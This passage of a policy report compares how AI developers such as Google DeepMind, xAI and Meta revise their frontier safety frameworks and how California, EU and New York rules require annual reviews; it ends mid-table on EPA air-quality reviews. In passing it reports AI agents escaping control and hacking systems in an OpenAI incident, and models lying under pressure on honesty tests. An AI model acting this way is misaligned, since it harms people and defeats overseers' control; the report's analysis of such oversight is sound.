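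Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, attributed version 3.0 to outside collaboration, evolving good practice and "lessons learned from implementing previous versions", but did not say what the lessons were. They wrote that they had sharpened the thresholds to identify the threats that most needed rigorous treatment. That aim could justify dropping the threshold for attacks on weakly defended organisations, but they did not mention that change. The new manipulation threshold built on the company's own research. Google added it five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, so two leading developers drew opposite conclusions about a similar danger in the same year.

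Google announced version 3.1 in a short note added to the September post, saying tracked levels would help it spot less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI, calls the revision a meaningful improvement, mainly because of these levels and the stronger security. The new security standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. However, Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The analyst also found the definitions vague, since Google does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, and saw little accountability to anyone outside the company.

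Google can loosen its rules without revising the framework by resetting an alert threshold. It may do this if it finds that a model that triggered the alert is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable. Google should correct a badly set threshold, but it does not promise to announce the change, and the yearly review may come months later.

### The councils

Google named no reviewing body in version 1.0 but named three in version 2.0: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It gave these as examples of the bodies that would approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework, but not the framework's rules themselves.

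Version 3.0 replaced the named reviewers with "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which review both the updated framework and the yearly assessment. That assessment covers the quality of the rules as well as adherence to them. On paper the review is broader, but it is harder to tell who conducts it. When the Future of Life Institute compared companies' governance after version 3.0 came out, it had to cite version 2.0 to say who made the decisions at Google DeepMind.

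Google added a section on governance to version 3.1, but it is three sentences long and names nobody. The councils may well still exist and do the same work. The GovAI analyst pointed out that the section does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

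Google does not appear to have published any of the AGI Safety Council's reviews, or the assessment that should have preceded version 3.1. It does publish detailed reports on individual models. The one on Gemini 4 Argon covers the critical and tracked levels and includes outside testing, so Google was using the structure of version 3.1. But a report on one model does not show whether the company has kept to its framework over a year. Anthropic's review of its first year under its own framework, in which it admitted four shortfalls, remains more informative on this point than anything Google has released.

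### Regular revisions without a schedule

The even spacing is unlikely to be pure chance. The first and last versions are 700 days apart. If Google had picked the dates of the two versions in between at random, the probability of all three gaps being at least 207 days would be (1 − 3 × 207/700)², or about 1.3%. But three gaps are a small sample, and people tend to notice such patterns only after the fact.

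A regular pattern can also arise without a deliberate cycle, if a team needs about half a year to draft a revision and get it approved, then starts the next one soon after. Outside events may have set some of the dates. Version 1.0 came out four days before the Seoul summit, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that version 2.0 came out the week before the Paris summit.

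Google's revisions kept its framework current, which is one purpose of a fixed review cycle. Google would have waited about four months on average to correct a fault in the next version, compared with six under an annual cycle. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public on 30 September 2026. Version 3.1 was already in place by then, and the thresholds Google used to assess the model had been public for more than five months. In the weeks before it released Astra, by contrast, OpenAI was still working out what a Critical model required. Google can also leave some decisions until late, though, because version 3.1 lets it choose the specific safeguards once a model reaches a threshold.

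The revisions were less useful to outsiders who wanted a say. Google consulted some experts on version 2.0 and thanked METR, GovAI, the UK AI Safety Institute and others for their input. But critics it did not consult had no announced date to prepare for and no public draft to comment on. The spacing of the revisions also did not keep Google from loosening its rules. All three revisions loosened some of them, and Google could have made those changes at any other time.

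An outsider can reasonably infer from the dates that Google has people working on the framework and that its leadership is willing to approve changes. An outsider can't tell from them whether anyone examined how the old rules had performed, or whether the company had followed them. The average gap between versions is 233 days, which would put the next one at 6 December 2026. If none appears by then, outsiders will have little basis for complaint, because Google has committed only to a review by the following April and may keep the result private.

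## xAI and other developers: missed deadlines and frameworks left unrevised

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, gave itself three months to produce the first revision of its safety framework and took more than six. Most of the other developers with a framework could not have missed a deadline in 2025, because they hadn't set one.

### A plan for three months

xAI published its first text in February 2025, the month in which the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), the company wrote: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." That is a plan rather than a commitment, and its starting date is slightly uncertain. The file name of one copy gives 10 February, and that of xAI's second copy (2025), which includes the same sentence, gives 20 February. The three months therefore ended on 10 or 20 May.

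The draft needed revision because xAI had written most of its limits as "X%", with an example in brackets. It said it would choose the tests and thresholds in a future version. Some of the examples were strict. On a test of practical virology, the suggested limit was 15%, when the best language models were already scoring about 35%.

The draft also applied only to "future models not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4, its next major model, in about September 2024, so the draft did not cover it. The first model in that disclosure to begin training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, just as the revision was due.

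The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, noticed that xAI had missed its 10 May deadline. TechCrunch reported this on 13 May in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* and found no acknowledgement of the deadline on xAI's official channels. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) covered it the next day. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay since. It published the revised framework, which does not mention the deadline, on 20 August 2025, 191 days after the earlier date on the draft.

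### What the delay cost

xAI released Grok 4 while the revision was overdue. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described the launch in July as lacking the documentation that its title refers to. The August framework dropped the exclusion for models already in development. Had xAI published it in May, Grok 4 would have been the first major model it had to satisfy. The delay may therefore have saved the company some work, though there is no evidence that this was the reason for it.

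The visible consequence was bad publicity. TechCrunch reported the missed deadline alongside a study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, which had called xAI's risk management "very weak". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* still cited the episode in 2026 and counted the August text as six months late because it considered the draft mostly placeholders.

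Ratings are a poor guide to the consequences of xAI's missed deadline. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with meaningful steps towards a structured framework. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) then ranked the company seventh, down from fourth, and gave it a failing grade. By then xAI had replaced the late framework twice, so the 2025 delay is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor rating.

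No regulator could fine xAI for missing a deadline it had set itself, and no customer is known to have left over it. Investors might eventually have cared more. WIRED reported on a letter from several watchdog groups about SpaceX, which had bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The groups, including Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit co-founded by OpenAI changelog critic Steven Adler, argued that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors viewed the combined company. The letter concerned xAI's whole record, of which the late document was a small part.

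### xAI's framework after the deadline

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, replaced the placeholders with two numerical limits. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The second limit was the draft's example figure, unchanged. It would permit the release of a model that lied in 49% of the tests.

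xAI's new policy dropped the draft's suggested limits on tests of dangerous knowledge and adopted one on how often Grok answers forbidden questions. A low answer rate mostly shows that the model refuses, and OpenAI had abandoned a similar measure for that reason four months earlier. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complained that the draft had thresholds for test results and the new policy did not, which is a little too harsh because the new policy's two limits are thresholds of a kind.

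xAI also softened its wording on emergencies. In the draft, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe, shut down a system if running it made the event materially and unjustifiably more likely, and examine afterwards what had gone wrong. In August it "may" do each of these things. The draft's rule that safeguards are adequate only if the model stays within the stated thresholds disappeared as well. On the other side, the August text described the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's filters were meant to block, which the draft had not done. The revision was mixed, and it included no changelog.

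xAI set no new deadline and said only that it would "continuously review and adjust" the framework. It did not say why it changed its approach, but it had just been criticised for missing a deadline and had an obvious reason not to set another.

The following week, Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said an engineer had taken the company's entire code base, according to AI Lab Watch. xAI had just stated that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. Code is not the same as a trained model, but AI Lab Watch reasonably points out that an outside group can also recruit an insider. No clause in the August framework made such an incident a reason for review.

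The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 30 December, two days before California's law on such frameworks took effect. It promised updates "before major new capabilities are launched, and in response to incidents". Both triggers are sensible, though xAI decides what counts as major. The company repeated the claim about security, adding examples such as encryption and access controls. It also repeated, almost word for word, that its models were less capable at cyberattacks than a human professional and that it therefore relied on training them to refuse.

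xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, reversed that assessment. xAI wrote that frontier models could already give meaningful help with finding targets, developing attacks and planning operations, and it added filters and monitoring for cyber misuse. This is the clearest case of learning in the four texts. The same revision removed both numerical limits. xAI instead promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and mentions "risk tiers" without defining them. The new promise is broader than the old limits because it covers development as well as release, but outsiders have no figure to check it against.

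Under the June text, xAI will also carry out a full risk assessment of its models and review its security goal at least once a year, but it will review the framework only "periodically". A serious incident may now lead to a smaller evaluation of the model, but the text no longer links it to an update of the framework. After missing one deadline, xAI revised its framework three times in just over ten months, but it has never again said when the next revision or review is due.

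### Eight other developers

The table quotes each company's promise. Most of the clauses come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and later versions, where they exist, come from the companies' own documents. "By March 2025" means that METR (2025) already included the framework in its March 2025 edition.

| Developer | First published | Promised review or trigger | Later versions | Promise kept? |
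|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | "We expect to update it in the future"; since 2026, "review it at least annually" | 1.1, July 2025; 2, 8 April 2026 | Updated as expected; first annual review due by April 2027 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" | February 2026 | Cannot be checked |
| Amazon | By March 2025 | "revisit this Framework at least annually"; also for "significant technological developments" | None found to December 2025 | Cannot be checked |
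| G42 | By March 2025 | "An annual external review"; a more advanced threshold once a model reaches one | None found to December 2025 | Cannot be checked |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | "regularly reviewed and updated" | None found to December 2025 | No date to miss |
| Cohere | February 2025 | "updated as we continue to develop new best practices" | None found to December 2025 | No date to miss |
| NAVER | By March 2025 | "continuously updated to keep up with changing environments" | None found to December 2025 | No date to miss |
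| Magic | By March 2025 | "we may update this threshold upward over time" | None found to December 2025 | No promise to review |

The last six rows stop at December 2025, so they would not show a version from 2026. There is probably at least one, because Zhu found more than one labelled version for seven of twelve developers, and only six are accounted for here: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. If Zhu counted the same twelve companies as METR, one of the remaining six has also revised its framework.

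Small edits are also easy to miss. METR's index of frameworks lists a last-updated date for only four companies, and Meta is not one of them, although it had already issued version 1.1.

None of the eight promises is known to have been broken, but this is weak evidence of compliance because three of the companies promised something outsiders cannot observe and four set no date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, found that vague commitments in the rest of the frameworks also made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept them. A developer that combined the best practices already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

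Microsoft promised the most frequent discussions, with the first two due in August 2025 and February 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says that the company will publish updates "where appropriate", but does not require it to report discussions that lead to no update. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February 2026, added two risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This revision seems connected to the second discussion. Microsoft has published nothing about the first, which may have taken place privately and led to no changes.

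Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) states that the company updated its approach to frontier risks over the past year. This suggests that people were working on the subject, but does not show that they met on schedule. Unlike Google and Anthropic, Microsoft kept its original wording on pausing: if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

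The first yearly reviews at Amazon and G42 were due by March 2026, after METR had made its comparison. If Amazon published nothing, that would be weak evidence of a missed review, because its clause calls for an update only "as necessary". G42 promised an external review, so someone outside the company should know whether it took place, but G42 did not promise to publish the findings.

Of the four companies without dates, NVIDIA promised regular reviews, while Cohere and NAVER promised updates without mentioning a review. NAVER's promise that its text will be "continuously updated" obliges it to do very little, because nobody reads that phrase as requiring constant changes.

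Magic's clause allows the company to raise its threshold, which would loosen the framework, and to replace the tests. It does not mention lowering the threshold if the models turn out to be dangerous sooner than expected. Magic's board receives a quarterly report on how the company is carrying out the policy and how its models perform on the tests. The board could notice an outdated rule from these reports, but it is not required to look for one.

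NVIDIA, Cohere and NAVER are also the three companies whose frameworks contain no capability thresholds, according to METR. A company has few reasons to revise a framework that consists mainly of general processes, because new test results rarely contradict them.

### Meta's two revisions

Meta published version 1.0 of its framework on 3 February 2025 and probably replaced it with version 1.1 on 14 July 2025. Both dates appear in Longterm Wiki's copy of Meta's newsroom announcement, but the policy database AGORA dates its copy of version 1.1 to February. *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) still describes the text as "the first iteration" and gives no interval for review. Meta had promised at Seoul to explain changes publicly, but it does not appear to have published any account of what it altered. The changes may have been trivial, but readers would need both versions to find out.

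Version 2 was a proper rewrite. Meta published it on 8 April 2026 under a new name, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and described it in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as significantly updated and more rigorous. The description is mostly fair:

- Meta added loss of control to the two risks it already covered, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.
- The old critical threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under the new one, it is enough that the model would "substantially contribute" to it, which should catch dangerous models earlier.
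- The chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk now decide on releases. The old text left this to an unnamed "leadership team".
- Meta must publish a report on its risk assessment for each major release, and update it promptly after a change such as a major incident.

The Future of Life Institute had criticised two of these points in December 2025, saying that Meta set its trigger for safeguards too high and left it unclear who made decisions. Meta may have been responding to this criticism or reached the same conclusions itself. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the summer index.

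Meta had previously written that it would "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The corresponding sentence in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* omits those words and refers only to a table of measures. Meta did not mention the omission in its announcement. Elsewhere in the framework's introduction, Meta says it would develop or deploy such a model once it has put safeguards in place and validated them.

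Version 2 also contains Meta's first promise to review the framework at least annually.

### Leaving the text alone

A safety framework can become less protective even if its text never changes. Because studies of loosening, such as Zhu's, count changes, a company that never revises its framework may look more steadfast than one that revises often.

Leaving a framework unrevised affects its parts differently. A fixed threshold usually becomes more restrictive over time because stronger models come closer to it, while a fixed list of risks covers less because models acquire abilities that nobody had listed. Tests also stop being useful once every model passes them. Under Microsoft's 2026 framework, the company uses a test for early warning signs only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. The company then has to replace an outdated test even if nobody revises the framework, but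 no such rule can add a missing risk.

The best-documented example of a framework left unrevised is Meta's, which covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons from February 2025 to April 2026. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. It then created a new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for it (Fortune, 2026). The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta considered the model capable enough to test for autonomous behavior that would be difficult to control, and found that it lacked the necessary abilities.

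Meta published the section on loss of control the same day. Its public framework therefore did not cover that risk while Meta was developing Muse Spark, even though Meta thought the model needed testing for it. Meta may well have been working from an internal draft, as its tests suggest, but outsiders could not compare the tests with rules fixed beforehand. If Muse Spark had shown dangerous autonomy in January, Meta would have had no published rule for responding.

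This was a fairly mild case because Meta updated its framework before releasing Muse Spark, its first new model since Llama 4. A developer that launched a model every two months would have released about seven in the same period.

An annual review clause would have helped Meta somewhat. A review would have been due on 3 February 2026, 64 days before the launch, if the year were counted from version 1.0. If it were counted from version 1.1, the review would not have been due until July, three months after Meta acted anyway. A minor edit can therefore postpone a review by months if the clause runs from the latest version. Under Microsoft's six-month interval, a review counted from version 1.0 would have been due in August 2025, when Muse Spark was presumably at an early stage.

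xAI's missed deadline showed that setting a date does not guarantee a revision. But because xAI had set one, a small watchdog group could spot the failure, and reporters could describe it in a sentence, within three days. Nobody could have written the same story about NAVER or Cohere. Companies that watched xAI's experience had some reason to conclude that it is safer to promise nothing precise.

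## Laws that require an annual review

xAI and NAVER can decline to name a date in their own frameworks, but a law can set one for them. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. The European Union expects the same through a code of practice, and New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three let a developer revise its framework at any time between reviews.

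### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its review duty on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it revisits and updates the framework and "any criteria that trigger updates". The law requires companies to disclose their triggers but doesn't specify any, and a company with none could probably say so.

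California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once per year. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Two law firm summaries overstate the yearly duty. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) says developers must "review and update" their frameworks at least annually, and ZwillGen (2025) says they must "annually update" them. The law's words "as appropriate" qualify the update but not the review, so a company that reviews its framework and finds nothing to change has complied. The publication rule fits this reading, because it applies only "if" a developer makes a material change.

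The law doesn't specify when the year begins. The most natural starting point is 1 January 2026, when the duty took effect, and OpenAI counts from that date in its Frontier Governance Framework. The first review would then be due by 1 January 2027. A company that first passes the revenue or computing threshold after 1 January 2026 would presumably start its year later.

The law also doesn't specify who must conduct the review, what evidence they must consider or whether they must write anything down. A company has to publish only material changes, so it can keep a review entirely private if the review leads to none. California's Department of Technology has a stricter duty. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must assess whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are still accurate and report its recommendations to the legislature.

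The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause doesn't mention a missed review. It covers failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident and failing to comply with one's own framework. If a company's framework promises an annual review, skipping it could therefore expose the company to the penalty. xAI's framework of June 2026 promises only "periodic" reviews, so xAI would still owe a yearly review under the law but would be harder to fine for missing it.

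### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

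The Code separates reviewing from revising more clearly than the California law. A signatory must conduct a "Framework assessment" every 12 months. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, "has been or will be materially undermined". Google DeepMind's trigger uses almost the same words. The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

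- The company is about to change how it develops models in a way that could foreseeably make the risk from one of them unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss suggests that the risk from one of its models is already unacceptable.
- The risk has changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new abilities.

The incident can involve another company's model if that model is similar to the developer's. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could therefore trigger an assessment at OpenAI's competitors as well as at OpenAI, if it cast enough doubt on the competitors' models.

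The assessment has two parts. For adequacy, the company examines whether its processes suit the risks of its models, given how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every instance since the last assessment in which it did not follow the framework, with the reasons. If further lapses are a risk, it must also draw up a plan to prevent them. The company doesn't have to publish the assessment, which otherwise resembles the review in which Anthropic admitted four shortfalls in 2024.

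After the assessment, the signatory must make any appropriate update "without undue delay". Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The framework must also remain "at least state-of-the-art", a standard that the California law does not contain. This requirement gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, some basis for objecting to a change that leaves a company well behind good practice elsewhere.

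A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework, and every update, within five business days of final internal approval. It doesn't have to send the assessment, but it must keep track of its main decisions about risk and provide that information on request, so the office can presumably find out what an assessment concluded. The office also receives a detailed report on each model, which the signatory must normally update at least every six months for its most capable models. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

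The Code is also more specific than California's law about who should be involved. To satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility, a large company can, among other things, assign oversight to a board committee and the monitoring of risk management to an executive who does not run research or product development. This makes it less likely that only the people planning a launch will judge the company's safety rules, though it doesn't guarantee an independent assessment.

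The 12-month period runs from when the company places "the model" on the market, which could mean that each new model restarts the period. A company releasing a model every two months would then never have to do a scheduled assessment. Signatories are to interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, which should rule that reading out. A signatory must also have approved its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. This rule appears in the measure on creating a framework, so it may not apply to later updates, even those made shortly before a launch.

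### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The act's section on frameworks, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has clauses on annual review and on publishing changes within 30 days that match California's almost word for word. The first review should be due by 1 January 2028, again assuming that the year starts when the law takes effect.

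New York differs in enforcement. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the listed violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework but not a missed review. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The office can write rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

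*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, states that Illinois has adopted a similar approach. There is no federal equivalent. Bills on frontier AI are before Congress, but it is unclear whether any of them would set a review cycle for safety frameworks. A future federal law could affect the state duties, since SB 53 yields to any conflicting federal law that pre-empts it.

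| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Interval | At least once per year | Every 12 months, or sooner if triggered | At least once per year |
| Triggers | The developer describes its own, if any | Reasonable grounds to doubt adequacy or adherence | The developer describes its own, if any |
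| Content of the review | Not specified | Adequacy over the next 12 months; lapses, reasons and remedies | Not specified |
| Who sees it | Nobody outside, unless a material change follows | The AI Office, probably on request | Nobody outside, unless a material change follows or the state office makes further rules |
| Limits on changes between reviews | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Stay state-of-the-art; include a changelog; notify the AI Office within five business days | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days |
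| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU penalty applies to breaches of the AI Act, and a signatory that departs from the Code might still show that it complied with the Act by other means.

### A rule loosened after two months

Suppose a company covered by SB 53 publishes its framework on 1 January 2026. On 1 March it raises a capability threshold so that its next model no longer needs stronger safeguards, and on 10 March it releases the model. California law would set these dates:

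| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | The company publishes its framework |
| 1 March 2026 | The company adopts the looser threshold |
| 10 March 2026 | The company releases the model, with a report summarising its risk assessments |
| 31 March 2026 | Last day to publish the new framework and a justification |
| 1 January 2027 | Last day for the first annual review |

The law permits the loosening. It doesn't distinguish between loosening and tightening. The company doesn't need anyone's approval or have to wait for its annual review. The company must give a justification, but the law sets no standard for it. A short statement that the old threshold was too cautious could be enough, provided the company doesn't mislead readers about the risk.

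The public could therefore learn the reasons three weeks after the release. The report that accompanies the model might alert a careful reader earlier, because it must summarise the risk assessments and other steps the company took under its framework.

However, waiting until 31 March would carry some legal risk. The law requires the company to comply with its published framework, and between 1 and 31 March the only published framework might still contain the old threshold. The attorney general could argue that the release on 10 March violated that framework. The company could reply that the law expressly allows 30 days for publication. A cautious company would avoid the argument by publishing the new text on the day it takes effect.

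If the company published on 10 April instead, it would be ten days late and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it published on time, it would still have to review the framework by 1 January 2027. If it had examined the whole framework in March, though, it could argue that this counted as a review and that the next one was not due until 1 March 2027. The law doesn't specify whether a revision counts as a review, but changing one threshold shouldn't be enough.

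If the company had also signed the EU Code, it would have had to send the new text and changelog to the AI Office by Friday 6 March, four days before the release. The office would have had little time to respond, and the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. In New York, the same events a year later would lead to the same deadlines as in California.

If California required developers to publish any material loosening of their frameworks 30 days before it took effect, the looser threshold could not have applied until 31 March. The company would have had to delay its model by three weeks or release it with the stronger safeguards.

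### Compliance and enforcement by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the first annual reviews under the California law are due within weeks. Several developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have already revised a framework this year and may say that they reviewed it first. Companies can keep separate documents for legal purposes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so a company that has revised its best-known policy has not necessarily reviewed the document the law covers.

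Some assessments under the EU Code should already have taken place. The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, so a signatory that released a covered model that month would have had to complete its first assessment by August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. Signatories don't have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can't tell which of them met the deadline.

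The best-known allegation under California's SB 53 is still the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which concerned whether OpenAI had followed its framework, not whether it had reviewed the framework. No penalty for breaking the review or publication rules appears to be public.

The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the department had demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The state sued OpenAI in November. The cover page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal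 policies and that it admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

SB 53 was a poor fit for the breach itself. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other parts of the definition cover catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. Even if an incident qualified, the developer would only have to report it to the state within 15 days. It would not have to review its framework unless it had made such incidents a trigger for a review.

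The lawsuit also suggests that it could be hard to check whether a private review took place. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If these claims are true, the state may have as much trouble getting the minutes of a meeting about a safety framework as it had getting records of break-ins.

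Employees may be a better source of information about whether a review happened. The staff most likely to know are those who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and SB 53 protects them if they report a suspected violation of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The public reports due from 2027 will help less because they will cover safety incidents and whistleblowing in aggregate, not whether each developer reviewed its framework.

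Some California officials already want stronger rules. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports on a new proposal to slow AI development with "speed limits".

### Discipline or paperwork

The first argument for these duties is that they apply to companies that would not otherwise commit to regular reviews. Most of the frameworks that METR compared set no interval for updates, but SB 53 sets one for every large developer it covers. Google DeepMind and Meta adopted annual reviews around the time these laws were being developed, though they might have done so anyway.

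Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked mainly bad publicity. Under these laws, a large developer may now have to pay a penalty for breaking its framework or for making misleading statements about its compliance. Whoever reviews the framework each year therefore has a practical reason to compare the text with what staff do. If the two differ, the company can change its behaviour or the text, and in California it must explain any material change to the text.

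Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors argue that such laws also help governments learn. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it, so that later laws can be based on better information. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU Code, so this argument comes partly from someone involved in the project. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports a similar view among the law's supporters, who see it as a first step towards transparency.

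The argument works better for incident reports and published frameworks than for California's annual review, because a review that nobody has to write up gives lawmakers no evidence. The review might still prompt a conscientious company to fix its rules, but a less conscientious one could comply by holding a short meeting once a year.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and calls the result "foundational but limited", with only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers had complied with their own safety protocols. The final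 law omits these audits and so requires no yearly check by anyone other than the developer.

Penalties can also encourage vaguer frameworks, as Cukierman and colleagues' work on exchange rates would suggest. The annual review gives a company's lawyers a regular chance to propose looser wording. California's maximum penalty is probably too small to make frameworks much vaguer. It is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the review duty covers, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. It is also too small to deter a company that expects to earn much more than the penalty by releasing a model early.

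A company is more likely to learn something from the EU assessment than from the other two, because the assessment must cover past lapses and the reasons for them, and because new evidence can cause it to happen earlier. Its main weakness is secrecy. California has nearly the opposite problem, since the public can read the changes to a framework and the reasons for them but may learn nothing about the review.

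New York could combine the two without new legislation. The new office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would further safety and transparency. It could ask each large developer for a short, dated statement after its annual review, explaining who took part, what lapses they found and why they did or did not change the framework.

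## Fixed review cycles in air-quality rules and monetary policy

California's first annual reviews of safety frameworks are only now falling due, and the oldest framework is little more than three years old. Air-quality regulators and central banks have worked with fixed review cycles for much longer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must by law review its air-quality standards every five years and usually finishes late. The Bank of Canada renews its inflation target every five years and has been finishing on time. No law required the US Federal Reserve to hold regular reviews, but in 2020 it promised one roughly every five years, and it completed the next one five days before the five years were up.

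### Air-quality reviews that run late

The EPA sets national limits for six common pollutants, including ozone and fine particles. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program explains that the agency must base them solely on public health and welfare, without considering cost. The limits still matter a great deal to industry because they affect where companies can build or expand plants.

The Clean Air Act's review clause, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, required a "thorough review" by the end of 1980 and requires another every five years after that. The head of the EPA must make any appropriate revisions and may also act "earlier or more frequently". The clause therefore sets a minimum frequency, like the ones in the California and New York AI laws.

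The table starts from the 1997 revisions of both standards, which *Air Quality Standards* (Blodgett and Parker, 2002) describes. Later decisions appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* and in *NAAQS* (2026), a survey of the six standards by the law firm Jenner & Block.

| Pollutant | Decision | Years since last decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
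| Ozone | March 2008 | 10.7 | Tightened |
| Ozone | October 2015 | 7.6 | Tightened |
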